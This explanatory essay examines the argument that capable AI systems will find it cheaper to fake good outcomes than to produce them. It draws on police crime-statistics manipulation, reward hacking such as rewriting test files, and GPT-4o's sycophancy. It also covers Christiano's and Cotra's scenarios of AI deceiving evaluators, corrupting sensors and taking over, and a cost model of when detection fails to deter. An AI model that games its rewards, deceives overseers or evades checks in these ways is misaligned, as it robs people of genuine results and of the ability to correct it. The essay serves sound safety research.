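# The argument that faking good outcomes gets cheaper than producing them as AI grows more capable

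## What does it mean to fake a good outcome instead of producing it?

People judge most AI systems by measured results: tests passed, ratings received, money earned. A system can get good results by improving the world, by corrupting the measurement, or by manipulating whoever judges it. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, argue that the two dishonest routes get easier relative to the honest one as AI grows more capable. Real improvement is limited by physical constraints such as building time or the length of a medical trial, while corrupting a record or persuading a judge mostly takes intelligence and access. If these researchers are right, sufficiently capable systems will tend to fake good results. Police forces had a version of this problem long before AI did.

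### Three ways to a lower crime figure

A city wants less crime. The mayor cannot observe crime directly, so the mayor watches the number of crimes on the police department's books and promotes or demotes commanders accordingly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used this example, preventing crime as against reducing reported crime, in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The number on the books is a product of three things:

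recorded crimes = crimes committed × share that victims report × share that officers file under a category that counts

Suppose that offenders commit 1,000 crimes, victims report half of them, and officers file 90% of those reports under a category that counts toward the crime figure, making it 450. A commander who needs a 10% drop, to 405, can get it by preventing 100 crimes. The commander also gets the drop, and the mayor sees the same 405, if the share of crimes that victims report falls from 50% to 45%, or if the share of reports that officers file in a counted category falls from 90% to 81%.

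The *outcome* is the state of the world that people want, here less crime. The *measure*, or proxy, is the observable sign that stands in for it, here recorded crimes. The *evaluator* is the person, institution or program that reads the measure and decides whether to approve. *Producing* means getting a good measure by bringing about the outcome, while *tampering* means getting one by corrupting the sensors, records, tests or data behind it. *Persuasion* means getting approval by changing what the evaluator believes or wants, without improving the outcome. *Faking* covers both tampering and persuasion.

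The Washington Times (2026) described a 554-page internal police investigation into altered crime records in Washington, D.C. One captain admitted to mislabelling crimes as less severe and blamed "extreme pressure" from commanders. Investigators counted 360 theft reports that the captain had downgraded to "taking property without right", an offence that the public daily crime report leaves out. A commander who had reclassified 157 offences said the changes were for accuracy. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

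The D.C. police records system made it easy to alter crime reports. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General, in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), found that authorised users could change an approved report, including the offence category, without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. The software logged the edits, but no unit routinely read the logs, and the department had disbanded its independent review unit around 2013. The inspectors did not test whether past figures were accurate, so their findings do not show how much tampering took place.

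Washington's fall in crime was at least partly real. According to NOTUS, in *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* (2026), police officers and close observers generally accept that the city has become much safer since a spike in violence in 2023. Homicides, which are about the hardest crime to hide, have fallen every year since. The former police chief denies manipulating statistics. The crime totals apparently reflect both real progress and altered records, and the totals alone can't show how much is due to each. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which an enforcer chooses both how hard to work and what to report. In the model, the effect of a policy change on reported crime does not equal its effect on true crime, and may overstate or understate it.

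Persuasion needs no access to the records. A police force can publicise its arrests and make residents feel safe on streets that are no safer. Frightening victims out of calling the police is harder to classify. Residents are evaluators, since they vote and complain, but they are also sensors, since their calls are the raw data. Silencing them both changes minds and corrupts the data, so it is faking whether we call it persuasion or tampering.

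Fear can greatly distort crime figures even when nobody intends it to. In 2008 the US government launched Secure Communities, a programme that passed the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) studied its effects using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. Hispanic victims became about 30% less likely to report crimes, and the rate at which Hispanic residents fell victim to crime rose by 16%. The number of reported crimes did not change, so an analyst with only police data would have seen no harm. The paper's 2026 version estimates that a 10% fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9%, presumably because offenders learn which victims won't call the police.

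The Office for Statistics Regulation removed the National Statistics accreditation from police recorded crime figures for England and Wales in 2014 after an assessment, as it recounts in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). The figures still lacked accreditation ten years later.

How easy it is to fake a good outcome depends heavily on access and capability. *Access* is what a person or system can reach and change, such as files, networks, sensors and other people. *Capability* is how well an AI system plans, predicts and acts across tasks. The captain in Washington needed very little cleverness because the job came with edit rights, while an outsider without a login would have needed a good deal.

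An AI system that writes software and is judged by passed tests is in a similar position to the commander judged by recorded crimes. It can repair the program, alter the tests, or write an account of its work that convinces the reviewer to approve it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for catching this kind of faking, counts a change to the evaluation code or its surroundings as tampering if it alters what the grader measures instead of improving the solution. Examples include editing a verifier or rewriting a scoring script.

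Researchers usually use the umbrella term *reward hacking* for scoring well in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. The term covers more than faking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the system follows the rule without fulfilling its purpose. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the system finds a bug or an omission in its environment that lets it skip the task.

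### What a score leaves out

Developers train modern AI models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from people, another AI model, or an automatic check such as a suite of tests. *Human-feedback training* is the version that reinforces whatever human evaluators rate highly.

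Suppose a model has to make a broken program pass ten tests, and earns a reward only if all ten pass. Repairing the program works one time in five, while rewriting the test file so that everything passes works every time. Training adjusts the model based only on the reward. If the model tries both approaches equally often at the start, training reinforces rewriting five times as often as repair, and rewriting soon displaces repair. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the model. But the model must be capable enough to discover the trick and have permission to edit the test file.

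Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the same point in mathematical form. They define the "proxy gap" as r\* − r̃, where r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward that developers can compute. Computing r̃ reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. In their example, a flawed grader might rate a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument equally. Automatic checks have the gap too, because a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there. As part of a hypothesis, Wang and colleagues also suggest that training pushes models towards behaviour that the grader misjudges, because high scores take less computation there. Faking a good outcome would then take less computation than producing one.

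OpenAI described a failure of this kind after it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update included, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and the model proved sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably contributed, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

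An evaluator who opens the test file can give a score of zero if the model has rewritten it, and training will then discourage rewriting. But this depends on the inspection, because training on the score reflects only the distinctions the evaluator drew.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Once rewards depend on a number, people find ways to change it that have little to do with what it used to measure.

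Goodhart's law also covers cases where nothing is faked. A university department trying to raise its publication count may send journals many variations on a single paper, all of them genuine. Optimising a proxy doesn't always make things worse, either. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a toy world where what matters is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty. Resources are limited, and the optimiser counts only happiness, so it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 if the world starts with three units of each good, but rises slightly from 4 if it starts with two of each. Goodhart's law is therefore not enough to support the claim that AI systems will come to fake their results.

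### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers and customers select AI systems for the approval those systems win from evaluators.
2. The cost of producing an outcome has a *physical floor*, a part that more intelligence cannot remove, such as materials, construction time or the length of a medical trial.
3. The cost of faking the outcome falls as capability and access grow.
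4. *Detection risk*, meaning the chance that someone discovers a fake together with what discovery costs the faker, does not make up the difference.
5. The system has no independent aversion to faking.

Therefore, beyond some level of capability, faking is the cheaper way to win approval, and the system will fake.

In the first premise, selection includes training, companies' choices about which version of a model to release, and customers' choices about which to buy. OpenAI selected for approval when it decided to launch the April update based on positive signals from users.

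The second and third premises rest on the difference between what has to change to produce a good outcome and what has to change to fake one. Preventing burglaries takes patrols, locks and street lighting, and even with a brilliant plan, somebody still has to fit the locks. Faking a drop in burglaries means changing a database or someone's beliefs.

Detection can lead to serious penalties. Thirteen senior police officials in Washington, for example, face possible dismissal. But stronger deterrents don't reliably reduce manipulation. In Gibilisco and Horz's model, strengthening the deterrents against data manipulation by the enforcer can increase misreporting.

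Unlike the others, the fifth premise is an assumption about what the system wants. An officer who cares about burglary victims will not reclassify a burglary, however easy that is, because the new label does nothing for the victim. An AI system that cared about the outcome itself would likewise leave the test file alone. The premise does not require malice, only indifference to the outcome, because a system that cares only about the score will get it in whichever way takes less effort. A system with a mild distaste for faking could still do it if it saved enough effort, but the argument's conclusion would not hold for a system that firmly refused to fake, however much effort faking saved.

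Good behaviour in training does not show developers which kind of system they have. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains that training selects behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. A model might score well because it seeks reward, because it seeks deployment as a means to some other long-term goal, or because it has picked up a set of narrow habits that happen to earn full marks. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment, depending on their motives.

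The 2025 essay also gives some reason to expect the wrong motives. It imagines a coding system that is rewarded partly for passing tests, a few of which are mistaken. A system that aims only to pass the correct tests will earn less reward than one that also satisfies the mistaken ones. So when the reward is flawed, training favours other motives over the ones developers intended. The essay counts this as evidence against the intended motives but does not rule them out. The first premise therefore somewhat supports the fifth but does not prove it.

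### Relatively cheaper, or cheaper now?

The argument claims that as AI grows more capable, faking a good outcome takes less work relative to producing one. This is easy to confuse with the claim that faking already takes less work than producing. Suppose a task takes 20 hours to do properly and 100 hours to fake convincingly, and a more capable system cuts those figures to 15 and 50. Faking used to take five times as long as doing the task properly and now takes a little over three times as long. This is the trend the argument predicts, even though doing the task properly is still faster.

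Faking an outcome can be easier than producing it even if AI progress isn't widening the gap. Relabelling a theft in Washington took an edit to a record, which is surely less trouble than preventing a theft, and it didn't involve AI. The difficulty of faking also varies by task. Even within the same department, hiding a homicide is much harder than relabelling a theft. The conclusion requires the trend to continue until faking takes less effort than producing, and there is no reason this should happen at the same level of capability for every outcome.

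How often today's models cheat on a benchmark is evidence about the present. Even a comparison between models may reveal little about the trend as AI grows more capable, because the models usually differ in more than capability. For that reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, does not infer any general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models are from the same family, so the gap probably reflects the extra training more than any difference in size. A direct test of the trend would have to vary capability while keeping the training method, tools and tasks the same.

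## Who made the argument, and what did they say?

The argument comes mainly from two pieces by Paul Christiano, from 2019 and 2021, and a long 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nobody seems to have published it as five numbered premises. Cotra names Christiano as the biggest influence on her views about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, so the two did not reach their conclusions independently. Both describe imagined futures, but they give different reasons why AI systems would fake good outcomes instead of producing them.

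### Goals that yield to trial and error

Christiano's main example in *What failure looks like* is a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote can't use these methods, because no quick signal shows whether the help did any good. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

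The essay lists several such pairs besides reported and actual crime. It is easier to reduce a person's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live good lives, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than to increase their real control over resources. Christiano thinks the easy goals already have a large advantage and that machine learning "will widen the gap", because it can try a huge number of strategies. Such a search needs a score for every attempt, and only progress on the easy goals can be scored this way.

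Helping Bob think is hard because nobody can score the attempts. This reason is different from the physical floor, since helping him think needs no building materials or medical trial.

Christiano expects the pattern across society. He expects companies to move from earning profits by providing things that consumers value to manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who want to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. Police forces create a false sense of security, suppress complaints and hide their failures, while lawmakers offer convincing stories and weaken the public's ability to see problems. Most of this is tampering or persuasion, but theft is neither, since a thief's profits are real and the accounts may be accurate. Christiano's category is therefore a bit wider than faking, because it includes any way of raising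 a measure without producing the outcome it is meant to track.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice the failures, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Then the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error from something measurable. A country that abruptly slows its use of AI falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because one of the systems' goals is to make things look prosperous. Christiano says that none of these concerns is new.

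The second half of the essay is about systems that do well in training as a way to gain influence. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. That guess is relevant to the premise that AI systems have no independent aversion to faking.

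### Better sensors, then corrupted sensors

In 2021 Christiano told a longer story, mostly about how people try to fix the problems that arise. AI systems run factories, finance and much of national defence. People can no longer assess the systems' designs, so they judge them by results. The early problems are ordinary fraud. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

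People can fix all of these problems. When a fraud comes to light, they heavily penalize the system responsible, and when an audit turns out to be wrong, they train on the corrected figures. They add satellites and other independent indicators. The systems learn that a favorable report is worth little if someone exposes it as false the next year. Then people audit the auditors, watch them on camera, and back up each camera with a hundred others. For a long time these measures work, and people get beautiful new homes and better products.

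The repairs also change what a successful fake requires. A small fraud leaves some sensor or witness untouched, so the system is penalized later. To avoid the penalty, it would have to control every sensor and everyone who might later correct the record. Improving the sensors therefore rules out small fakes but not one on that scale.

Meanwhile the world becomes incomprehensible. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and the machines that design and inspect them are just as hard to understand. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs always find frightening stories because they are trained to, and people can no longer tell which stories are true. Finally the machines plant security flaws in some sensors, destroy others, and seize the data centres. They replace the training data so that it always shows good news, and they stop or kill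 anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected. The risk that a system learns some goal other than the one training rewards also turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts, which is not a probability for the story as a whole. He also thought its pace, about three years from a rather strange world to a completely transformed one, was a bit fast.

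One reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, they could train systems to explain the danger to them, so the plot has to rest on things that humans can't follow even when someone points out the catches. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. The story's ending requires this failure of human understanding as well as smarter machines.

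### Why honesty can at best tie

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, sets the problem in a single company, Magma, rather than in society as a whole. Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research from a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with human judgements as a central part of the reward.

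Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures. She does not claim that the first and third assumptions are true. She uses them to ask what would happen without special precautions, and concludes that an AI takeover would be more likely than not.

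By the end of training, Alex understands its own situation, including how its developers produce its rewards and what biases they have. Cotra argues that it will then learn to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible while knowingly ignoring what people intended whenever doing so earns more reward. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the news than by announcing it. In a modern company, it might neglect to protect a supply chain against rare shortages and improve its daily efficiency instead, because that is what managers notice.

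The core of her argument is a comparison between two strategies. Where honesty earns the highest reward, a model that plays the training game can simply be honest, so the strategies tie. Where deceit earns more, the game player wins. Honesty can therefore tie overall only if training contains no situation in which Alex could tell that deceit would pay. Cotra gives no formula, but one can write the game player's advantage as:

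advantage = (lies that work × gain from each) − (lies that fail × penalty for each)

Suppose that lying would raise a model's score on 10 out of 1,000 training tasks, and that a successful lie gains one point while a failed one loses five. A model that lies on exactly those 10 tasks finishes 10 points ahead of an honest one. If it also lies on three other tasks and gets caught, it loses 15 points and finishes five behind. So an honest model can win rather than just tie when the dishonest one makes mistakes. Cotra's claim holds for a model that judges its evaluators very well. Capability matters to her argument because a more capable model should find more of the lies that work and tell fewer that fail.

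Cotra thinks better evaluators would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If more careful evaluators cut the 10 opportunities to two, a model with perfect judgement would still come out two points ahead. In her *Appendices* to the essay, she considers a series of evaluators in which 6th graders judge how honestly Alex treats 3rd graders, 9th graders judge how it treats 6th graders, and so on. Alex might conclude that somebody better informed is always watching and that honesty is the safe policy. But Alex would know that the series ends with the best evaluators Magma can hire. It could act as though they were judging every answer and still exploit their mistakes.

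Several other safeguards run into similar limits:

- Magma could demand justifications. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are cheap and decisive, and less well in policy, economics or sociology, where people have to weigh softer evidence. A system may also find it much easier to learn something than to justify it to people, a difficulty discussed in a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.
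- Evaluators with different politics and backgrounds might cancel out some of each other's errors. Flattery works on nearly everyone, though, and Alex could often guess who was judging.
- Staged temptations, with a penalty for giving in, would make Alex wary of real ones. But if Alex found a software flaw that no human knew about, it could be fairly sure that nobody had planted it as a test.
- Magma could punish bad behaviour that it discovers later. Alex might then learn to avoid only the acts that people are likely to discover.

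Cotra grants that such measures would remove most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code. She worries about the deceit that people can't detect.

She also considers whether training might produce honest models even when honesty gets less reward. Telling the truth may be simpler than maintaining a lie, or a model may learn early that tricks are wrong and keep avoiding them, as most children do with stealing. She is not persuaded, because deceit would still get more reward and training would keep reinforcing it. This is a judgement about how training works, and she writes that she is "not confident even this narrow claim is right".

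Cotra would change her mind most if someone showed a flaw in her reasoning. She also describes an experiment that would count against her view. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then design training that rewards using it, say by approaching red objects. They would correctly predict in advance that the model will do something else, such as approaching purple objects. Many such successes, across different fields, would show that people can foresee when training fails to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Cotra put little weight on the experiments available in 2022, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. She compared studying them to aliens studying mice to learn whether humans will conquer the aliens' planet.

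### What the comparison of costs rests on

Christiano compares how easy it is to pursue different goals, and Cotra compares how much reward different strategies earn. Two strategies can earn the same reward but take very different amounts of work, so Cotra's result does not show that faking good outcomes takes less work than producing them. None of these texts proves anything about how much work either one takes.

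The closest thing to a direct comparison of effort and risk is in Cotra's appendices, and it counts against tampering. Alex might edit the logs of its own actions, interfere with the website where evaluators enter scores, or bribe an employee, but Cotra considers all this more speculative than playing on people's biases. Discovery would bring a heavy penalty, opportunities might be rare, and Alex might find it easier, in time or computation, to earn its reward in more normal ways, which would still include a good deal of manipulation. At least in the laboratory, she therefore expects persuasion mixed with real work more than tampering.

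She thinks this changes once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work in the outside world. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. By then Alex could show them impressive records it had made up, or take control of the rewards by force.

Neither author relies on a physical floor on the effort that real improvement takes. In Christiano's second story, robots build factories and power plants at unprecedented speed, and in Cotra's, the copies of Alex produce decades' worth of inventions in months. Real improvement becomes far easier in both stories, but people's ability to check the results doesn't keep pace. It is reasonable to interpret these texts as claiming that faking good outcomes becomes easier than producing them, but the premise about the physical floor needs support from elsewhere.

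### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The economist Robin Hanson objected within weeks of Christiano's first essay. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treated the scenario as an example of a familiar problem in economics. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do something but can't see everything the agent knows or does. The agent can use this to earn more than the job requires, and the principal may get less of what they wanted. Economists call the agent's extra earnings *agency rents*.

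Hanson thought it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If an agent produces $100 of value and the principal loses $10 of it, an agent who produces $200 might cost the principal $20. The loss doubles, but the principal keeps $180 instead of $90. Hanson argued that Christiano would be right only if the losses grew so much faster than the gains that people ended up worse off, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to support that.

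That literature identifies things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can coordinate. But it "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents, and they usually predict modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer advisers, and says the burden of argument is on anyone who thinks AI is different.

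Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the objection to Christiano and reported his answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano said that his scenario does not need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and humans would lose influence relative to them even as they grew wealthier. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Christiano thus answered Hanson's point about the size of the losses with a narrower claim than many readers had seen in his essay. Carlier and Davidson call Hanson's reading reasonable, given the original wording.

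They also argue that agency theory can't settle the matter. They searched extensively and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models usually assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In one exception, which is close to faking, an employer does not realise that a worker can inflate short-term performance in ways that harm the firm's future. The worker does so and gains, and the employer loses. But this result follows almost immediately from the assumptions, which may be why economists have rarely studied such cases.

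Hanson replied that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position, since he had made a claim about the burden of argument and had not said that the literature gives strong evidence against Christiano. He called their complaints generic, because people can call any theory's models limited and sensitive to assumptions. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real failures. Carlier and Davidson answered that such models teach little because their conclusions follow so directly. Hanson responded that supply and demand is also a simple model and is still useful.

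Hanson is right that economics has no finding that smarter agents are worse. But a model that makes every agent perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents get smarter, because intelligence never varies in it. The model also uses a fixed list of actions, while a more capable AI system may find actions that nobody thought to list. The lack of such a finding is therefore weak evidence against Christiano, and it doesn't support him either.

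The researcher Stuart Armstrong challenged the assumption about enforcement. He argued that economists mostly study settings where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and he used child monarchs as counterexamples. Edward V of England, for instance, lost his throne to his own protector, who became Richard III. One reader noted that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, so only a difference in the rates would show that the gap in ability matters. Carlier and Davidson suggest that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That assumes people would notice the agreements were being broken, which successful faking is meant to prevent.

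Researchers still apply agency theory to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it and the law of agency to analyse the risks from AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, extend it to systems where a supervising AI delegates tasks to other AIs that may have information it lacks.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

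In December 2019, a critic of Christiano's essay argued that people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it gives absurd results, and stop using it there. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet on an early IBM computer. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

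The critic also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, and asked why measurability should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning. National income is easy to measure, for example, but each country has at most a few hundred data points for a model to learn from.

People who replied expected most of the other weaknesses to fade as the technology improved, and thought the problem of measurement was the most likely to last. They also pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. An AI system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone checks its plan. The diet program had a flawed goal, but its failure was obvious because its output didn't disguise the vinegar as a reasonable meal, whereas an evaluator wouldn't notice a good fake.

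The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson cite, raised a broader doubt based on history. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better. This is evidence that pursuing proxies need not end badly, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which the systems pursuing the proxies can outthink the people who check them.

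Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asks why a society might be unable to stop using AI systems that serve it badly, a question Christiano's first essay answers in little detail. Competitors that stopped using AI would lose ground, and the people who profit from it would lobby against restrictions. The measures would look good, so nobody could be sure that anything was wrong. Workers would lose the skills to take over again, and eventually the systems themselves might resist correction. Clarke finds precedents for several of these obstacles, including the slow response to climate change, but calls the precedents far from decisive.

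Clarke also discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. It led to widespread misreporting, which people eventually discovered. Clarke suggests that tampering by AI might be harder to catch because machine learning systems are hard to interpret. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that developers can examine an AI model far more closely than anyone can examine a police captain's brain, so replacing individual officials with AI should not make tampering much harder to find. He acknowledged that this might not hold if a single system replaced the whole department.

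## When is faking the cheaper option?

Neither Christiano nor Cotra sets out the costs of faking and producing good outcomes side by side. Doing so takes a little algebra and shows which premises the argument depends on most. The cost model below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### The price of getting caught

Suppose approval is worth V to an AI system, producing a good outcome costs the system R, and faking one costs it F. The evaluator catches a fake with probability p, in which case the system loses the approval and incurs a further penalty, L. V, R, F and L must all be in the same unit, which could be money, computing time or reward.

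Producing leaves the system with V − R. Faking costs F whatever happens, brings in V if the fake goes unnoticed, and costs a further L if it doesn't. On average, faking leaves the system with:

(1 − p)V − pL − F = V − F − p(V + L)

Faking therefore pays better than producing when V − F − p(V + L) > V − R, or more simply when:

R − F > p(V + L)

The left side is the effort that faking saves. The right side is the average loss from getting caught. If V is 150 and L is 50, a system that gets caught is 200 worse off than one that gets away with it. Four cases show how the balance can tip:

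| Situation | R | F | p | Effort saved | Average loss | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | Faking |
| Both costs fall tenfold | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 6 | 40 | Producing |
| A physical floor holds R at 80 | 80 | 4 | 0.2 | 76 | 40 | Faking |
| Both costs are low and detection is rare | 10 | 4 | 0.02 | 6 | 4 | Faking |

At the starting point, faking saves 60 and risks an average loss of 40. If a more capable system can do everything with a tenth of the effort, faking still takes two-fifths as much effort as producing, but it saves only 6, while the average loss is still 40. With these numbers, faking stops being worthwhile once the effort required for both has fallen by a third.

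If greater capability lowers R and F alike and the penalty stays the same, the penalty deters faking more. This is a problem for the argument, which needs something else to make faking worthwhile. A physical floor can do this by keeping R high while F falls. Weaker detection can also do it. When the evaluator catches only one fake in fifty, the average loss drops to 4, and even a small saving is worth the risk.

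The floor still has to be high enough to make faking worthwhile, because even a free fake saves only R. If the average loss is 40, a floor of 30 would never be enough. In theory, a harsher penalty can also make up for weak detection. With p at 0.02, raising L from 50 to 1,000 brings the average loss back up to 23, well above the saving of 6.

The inequality depends on the difference between R and F, not on their ratio. Suppose R falls from 100 to 10 while F falls from 40 to 1. Faking used to take 40% as much effort as producing a good outcome and now takes 10%. But the effort it saves has fallen from 60 to 9, and at the original detection rate producing is still the better option. Faking can therefore keep getting easier relative to producing without ever becoming worthwhile.

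So far, honest work has always succeeded. If it succeeds only with probability s, it leaves the system with sV − R on average, and faking pays when:

R − F + (1 − s)V > p(V + L)

When both costs have fallen tenfold, as in the case where producing is the better option, a success rate of only half for honest work raises the left side from 6 to 81 and makes faking the better option again. Honest work has to succeed about 77% of the time to be the better option. A system that can't do the task at all can only fake the result or give up, and faking is better whenever V − F exceeds the average loss.

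The incentive to fake a good outcome is therefore strongest on tasks near or beyond the limit of what a system can do. Greater capability removes this incentive from any particular task by making success more likely. But people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, where the incentive may remain.

### Accepting the first plan that looks good

The cost model assumes that the system knows which of its plans are fakes. A system can also deliver fakes without knowing it. Suppose a program generates plans at random, and a checker accepts the first one that looks successful. A fraction r of the plans really succeed, and a fraction f only look successful. The first accepted plan is then a fake with probability:

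f / (r + f)

If 1 in 10,000 plans succeeds (r) and 1 in 1,000 only looks successful (f), a million plans will include about 100 successes and 1,000 fakes. The checker accepts both kinds, so the first plan it accepts is a fake 91% of the time. This happens even if nobody intends it, because fakes outnumber successes among the plans that pass.

Every accepted plan has a 91% chance of being a fake, however long the search runs. A checker that rejects 90% of the fakes lowers that chance to 50%, and one that rejects 99% lowers it to about 9%.

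If a more capable planner generated ten times as many good plans and ten times as many fakes, the chance of a fake would stay at 91%. Blind search involves no penalty, so only the ratio of fakes to successes matters. In the cost model, equal progress in faking and producing favoured producing, because the savings from faking shrank while the penalty stayed fixed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a real search of this kind. They had language models write many solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks, and used the tasks' standard tests as the checker. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find solutions that had passed the standard tests but were wrong. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the standard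 tests contained only integers. Such solutions are mistakes rather than tampering, but a checker that can't detect the errors will still accept them.

The more attempts a model made, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues explain that models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where correct solutions are rare and wrong ones are accepted more often. They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Accepting solutions is then worthwhile only while fewer than one in five are wrong. For all four models in that comparison, the best number of attempts was five or fewer.

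Stronger models, however, produced fewer false solutions, and the pattern held across several model families. On the same tasks and tests, greater capability apparently increased the supply of correct solutions faster than that of convincing wrong ones. This counts against the argument, at least for search without intent to deceive. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were simple, so the direction of the result is more informative today than the exact rates.

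### A number that passes for prime

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test as a mathematical example of how a search can return fakes. The test is a quick way to check whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a at random, raise a to the power n, and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. With a = 2, the number 5 passes because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The number 6 fails because 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6.

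Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail after a try or two. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when q − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime q that divides n. If n is prime, the only such q is n itself, so the condition always holds. The Carmichael number 561 has prime factors 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same result in both cases, so passing doesn't show which reason applies.

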